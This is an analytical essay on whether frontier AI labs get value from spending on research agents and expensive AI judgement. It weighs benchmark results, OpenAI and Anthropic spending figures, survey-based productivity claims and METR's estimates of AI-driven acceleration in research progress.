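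Based on their other figures, the extra thinking cost very roughly $140 per attempt. Each attempt used up to $100 of chip time, so a 28 percent saving on chips was worth at most $28, less than the thinking cost. If the same experiments had needed 100 chips instead of one, the same $140 of thinking would have saved up to $2,750. Expensive experiments therefore favour an agent that chooses its attempts well over one that needs many attempts. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain at all.

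Judgement is also where the evidence for AI is weakest. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researchers' 64 percent of the time, but the comparison covered only 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Because those moments were ones where the researcher had chosen badly, a competent model would probably do better at them even if its judgement were worse overall.

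Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose both results held for a model advising on ordinary work, where a share w of the researcher's moves are detours. The model's suggestion would be better more than half the time only if

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5

which requires w to be above 68 percent. Researchers at a frontier lab surely don't go wrong that often. (The sum is crude, because most real moves are neither detours nor especially strong.)

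The judge also knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's alternative, which might have gone badly too. The rise from Opus 4.5's 51 percent to 64 percent is more informative than the second figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests newer models are getting better at avoiding these mistakes.

Picking the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing a direction. The researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* distinguished high-level planning of directions from detailed planning of experiments. TasteVal tests only detailed planning, because everyone gets a fixed problem.

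Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, come closer to testing the choice of research direction. They gave agents the literature of four AI research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The human baseline is how closely the 2026 papers match one another, and the agents reached only 18 percent of that level for ideas. They often arrived at the same problems as the human researchers, but much less often at the same concrete approaches.

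Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI found that the AI proposals trailed the human papers most in their chance of success. They rated the proposals with no human counterpart worst, so good original ideas seem unlikely to explain the low match. Even populations of agents up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level.

This is fairly bad news for a lab that hopes to buy research directions, but the benchmark has weaknesses. Several of the models are small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so they don't represent expensive systems well. Matching human ideas may also be a poor measure of research ability, since people publish plenty of bad ideas and the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones did.

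The way researchers use agents partly fits the pessimistic view. OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably by August.

Token share measures use, though, not value. An agent can write hundreds of thousands of tokens while fixing code, but a plan for a $10 million run might fit into 2,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents at Opus 5.5's list price. Planning would therefore have a tiny share of tokens even if researchers relied on agents for every plan. OpenAI says they don't, because people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

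Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic argues that this may not hold progress back much. It says that breakthrough ideas are years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, agents can speed up most of the work while people keep choosing the directions. But somebody has to decide what to scale up, and that decision commits more money as the runs grow. The argument is a better reason to buy agents for incremental work than to think judgement has little value.

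For now, a lab that pays for an AI system's judgement should probably use it for advice on a few very expensive decisions. Suppose the system spends ten hours, at $2,000 an hour, looking for flaws in a planned $10 million run. This $20,000 review pays for itself if it stops one doomed run in every 500 it checks. False alarms make it less attractive. If cancelling a good run costs the lab $20 million in lost value, the system must stop more than two doomed runs for every good one it stops, and models that do badly when the researcher is already right might not manage that.

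The lab can test the adviser first by asking it to predict the results of experiments that researchers are going to run anyway. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), off-the-shelf models such as o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. Jaffe and Sherburn later asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of that gap around October 2030.

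If a system had a good record of predicting experimental results, a lab could justify paying much more for its advice on planned experiments. Building that record would cost the lab only the extra inference. The record would be weaker evidence that the system can choose research directions, because the lab sees results only from the experiments it runs. If the system recognised a good idea that everyone else had dismissed, its record would not show this unless the lab paid for the experiment.

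## How much do frontier labs already spend on agents for their researchers?

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In October, those amounts were $2,400 and $23,000, according to a follow-up report OpenAI published in November.

The median researcher used agents modestly at the start of the year. Tunguz, a technology investor, puts the median researcher's spending at $14 a day in late March, and Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* gives $162 for July. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The yearly amounts below assume 250 workdays.

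| 2026 | Median per day | Median per year | 90th percentile per day | 90th percentile per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $3,500 | – | – |
| July | $162 | $40,500 | – | – |
| Mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| September | $1,500 | $375,000 | $11,000 | $2.75 million |
| October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

OpenAI's average stock grant in 2025 was about $1.5 million, or $6,000 per workday. The median researcher's agents cost a tenth of that daily amount in August and 40 percent of it by October. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines to the usage data. If use kept doubling at that rate, the median researcher's agents would cost more than the average stock grant before the end of 2026, unless OpenAI ran short of chips first.

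The yearly amounts may be too low. OpenAI reports its agents' October running time per calendar day. If its spending figures are also averages that include weekends, they should be multiplied by 365, which would raise every yearly amount by 46 percent.

OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. Someone who runs experiments all day may therefore use far more than the median. The company's tracking misses some usage because its staff keep changing tools.

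### What an agent-hour costs

In August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 agent-hours, for every workday of human labour. Dividing $600 by 24.8 doesn't give the cost of an agent-hour, because the $600 is the median person's usage, while the 24.8 hours is a mean, which the heaviest users raise considerably. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the top 1 percent of the company's daily users were already running more than 60 agent-hours a day in June.

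The percentiles do set a floor under average spending. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40 percent used at least $600, the average was at least

(0.1 × $7,000) + (0.4 × $600) = $940

or $38 per agent-hour. The same sum for October gives at least $3,260 a day. By then the agents ran 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is 45.6 agent-hours, so an agent-hour cost at least $71, or about $50 if the spending figures leave out weekends. Either is well above the $18 in the earlier example, so OpenAI's agents must be using more tokens per hour than the example assumed, or more expensive ones.

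(The 5.7 can't go straight beside August's 3.1 either. If people work five days in seven, 3.1 per human workday is about 2.2 per calendar day, so running time rose roughly 2.6-fold in two months.)

Are the agents good value at $50 to $70 an hour? OpenAI estimates that they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The replacement formula turns these rates into break-even prices. Suppose the researcher costs $850 an hour and each hour of work needs $100 of experiments and ten minutes of supervision:

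| Task length | Break-even price in March | Break-even price in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | −$23 | $195 |
| 4–8 hours | −$118 | $91 |

On these assumptions, agents weren't worth using for such tasks in March even if inference was free. By October they were worth more than they cost, provided an agent got through at least an hour's work in an hour. That would explain a good part of the rise in spending. But the supervision and experiment costs are guesses, and if experiments cost $2,000 an hour, all four prices would still be far below zero. OpenAI also warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. The rates include only unaided successes, so they leave out tasks where an agent needed a little help but still saved time.

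### What would researchers give up?

OpenAI presumably keeps spending more on agents because it expects to get its money back. The growth in its spending is therefore some evidence that the last dollar spent on agents returns at least a dollar.

These dollar amounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that the company hasn't disclosed what the usage costs it. At Anthropic's average ratio of revenue to serving cost, $2,400 of tokens would cost OpenAI about $350 if no customers were waiting for the chips.

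Researchers may not pay even the $350 themselves. People who don't pay the bill have reason to start another agent whenever it might help at all. Uber used up its yearly AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use AI tools, and then capped their spending, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*. Accenture found that much of its token bill came from non-technical staff doing jobs like turning PDFs into presentations.

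OpenAI's researchers probably have better uses for their tokens than that. Still, the tenfold gap between the median and the 90th percentile could mean that heavy users have found more valuable work for agents, or only that they are less careful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are hesitant. If so, spending could keep rising as more people get used to running many agents, even if the models don't improve.

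An OpenAI survey avoids some of this by asking research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Among 101 respondents, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Both answers convert very roughly to dollars. At $2,000 of experiment compute per researcher-hour, 30 percent of the compute is worth $4,800 per researcher per day. A team of ten at $850 an hour each costs $68,000 a day, so losing four of them saves $27,200, or about $4,500 for each of the six who stay. Either way, researchers seem to value their agents at about twice the $2,400 list price of the median researcher's daily usage.

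The answer about compute is more useful because it bears on the best-use test. These researchers know which experiments they would lose, and they still said they would give up nearly a third of their chips to keep the agents. But nobody actually had to give up chips, so they may have overstated how many they would trade. The question was also about losing the agents entirely. A researcher could get enormous value from the first $500 of agent time each day and almost none from the last $500, and would still give up a lot of compute to avoid losing all of it.

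In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. The options had no prices attached, but if the engineer costs as much as OpenAI's average employee, that is $6,800 a day, compared with perhaps $2,400 for the agents. The lab would then have made the same choice based on cost.

### Anthropic's agents

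Anthropic has described its agents mostly by number. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported about 30,000 agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform, or nearly six per employee. OpenAI's October figure works out to 1.9 per researcher at any one time, so Anthropic's count probably includes agents that are waiting for something.

If all 30,000 agents ran continuously and each used $50 of tokens an hour, they would use $13 billion of tokens a year at list prices, which would cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion in compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on training, research and internal use, so its agents would account for about 7 percent of that.

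The same post introduced the R&D Automation Index, which is the source of the figure that Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model could easily overrate work done by another copy of itself. A rise in the index also may not mean an equal rise in value, because the tasks Claude leads may be the least important ones.

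### More tokens or more research?

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that output for the typical OpenAI research employee has risen 124-fold since December. This must mean token output, because a research speedup anywhere near that large would be visible in OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's own measure shows little acceleration in model progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. On OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds since late 2024. The two versions differ, so the 17 percent gap may not reflect faster progress. Most of the growth in agent use is also too recent to have affected a finished model.

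People who use agents report much bigger gains. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

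Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the 12 as very weak evidence because people answered informal Slack polls with little thought. Another problem is that the median respondent in METR's (2026) survey of technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason may be that agents make it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR also found tentative reasons to think that even these answers could be too high.

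The amount of code people write is a less subjective measure, but it is hard to interpret. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that its researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition may not hold, given Anthropic's own doubts about the figure. Kwa also notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

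Estimates for the company as a whole are lower. In its system card for Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's finding in November that Anthropic had doubled its pace seems at first to contradict this. The doubling is relative to March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to well-specified tasks, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. But METR doesn't credit AI with all of it. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. AI's contribution is then

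0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 0.72

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still short of a doubling. METR also had scores from newer, unreleased models. Without the most recent of them, the index had sped up by only about 1.7 times in total, before any allowance for other causes.

Staff can be 12 times as productive at a company that moves only 1.7 times as fast if chips are a bad enough bottleneck. In the CES model used earlier, with labour and compute equally important and an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold increase in labour gives 1.6 times as much research and a twelvefold increase gives only 1.8 times as much. The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much agents help them, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

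Anthropic may also have sped up less than METR thinks. METR says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a lab can also spend more on people, data and experiments. Outsiders can't settle the matter because parts of METR's report are redacted.

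If METR is roughly right, the agents look like a bargain on average. AI contributes 0.72 of Anthropic's current pace of 1.9, which is more than a third of its progress, while using perhaps 7 percent of its research compute. The agents would still look like a bargain if both estimates were off by a fair amount, but this doesn't show that adding another thousand would be one too.

### Would a lab pay for something dearer?

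The agents this money pays for are well short of human level. Naam estimates that they succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Researchers told OpenAI that every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra came from people. Pretraining researchers for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

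The spending shows that a lab could afford a few copies of a very expensive system. Ten instances that each do four hours of work per hour, at the top reference price of $2,000 per human-equivalent hour, would cost

10 × 24 × 4 × $2,000 = $1.92 million a day

OpenAI has roughly 4,000 employees. If a third of them are in its research organisation, which is a guess, their agent use is already worth at least $4.2 million a day at the same kind of list price. All ten instances would cost less than half of that.

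The lab may not want to, though. OpenAI's researchers are buying a large amount of fairly cheap work. By mid-October more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, so even $23,000 a day pays for several agents rather than one very good one. At $2,000 per human-equivalent hour, the median researcher's $2,400 would buy 72 minutes of human-level research. Some researchers would choose that over a day with several ordinary agents, at least when they were stuck on something important, but hardly any would choose it for fixing code or watching a training run.

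OpenAI's median spending rose from $162 a day in July to more than $600 by mid-August, climbing steeply from late July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guesses that the climb began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers nearly quadrupled their spending within weeks of getting a more capable model. But they may have paid more per token for the same amount of use, and they didn't have to give up anything to spend more.

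A lab could learn more by giving each research team a fixed allowance of chips to divide as it likes between experiments, ordinary agents and a few hours of the most expensive system available. If a team kept giving up its own experiments to use the expensive system, that would be much better evidence of the system's value than high spending from someone else's budget.
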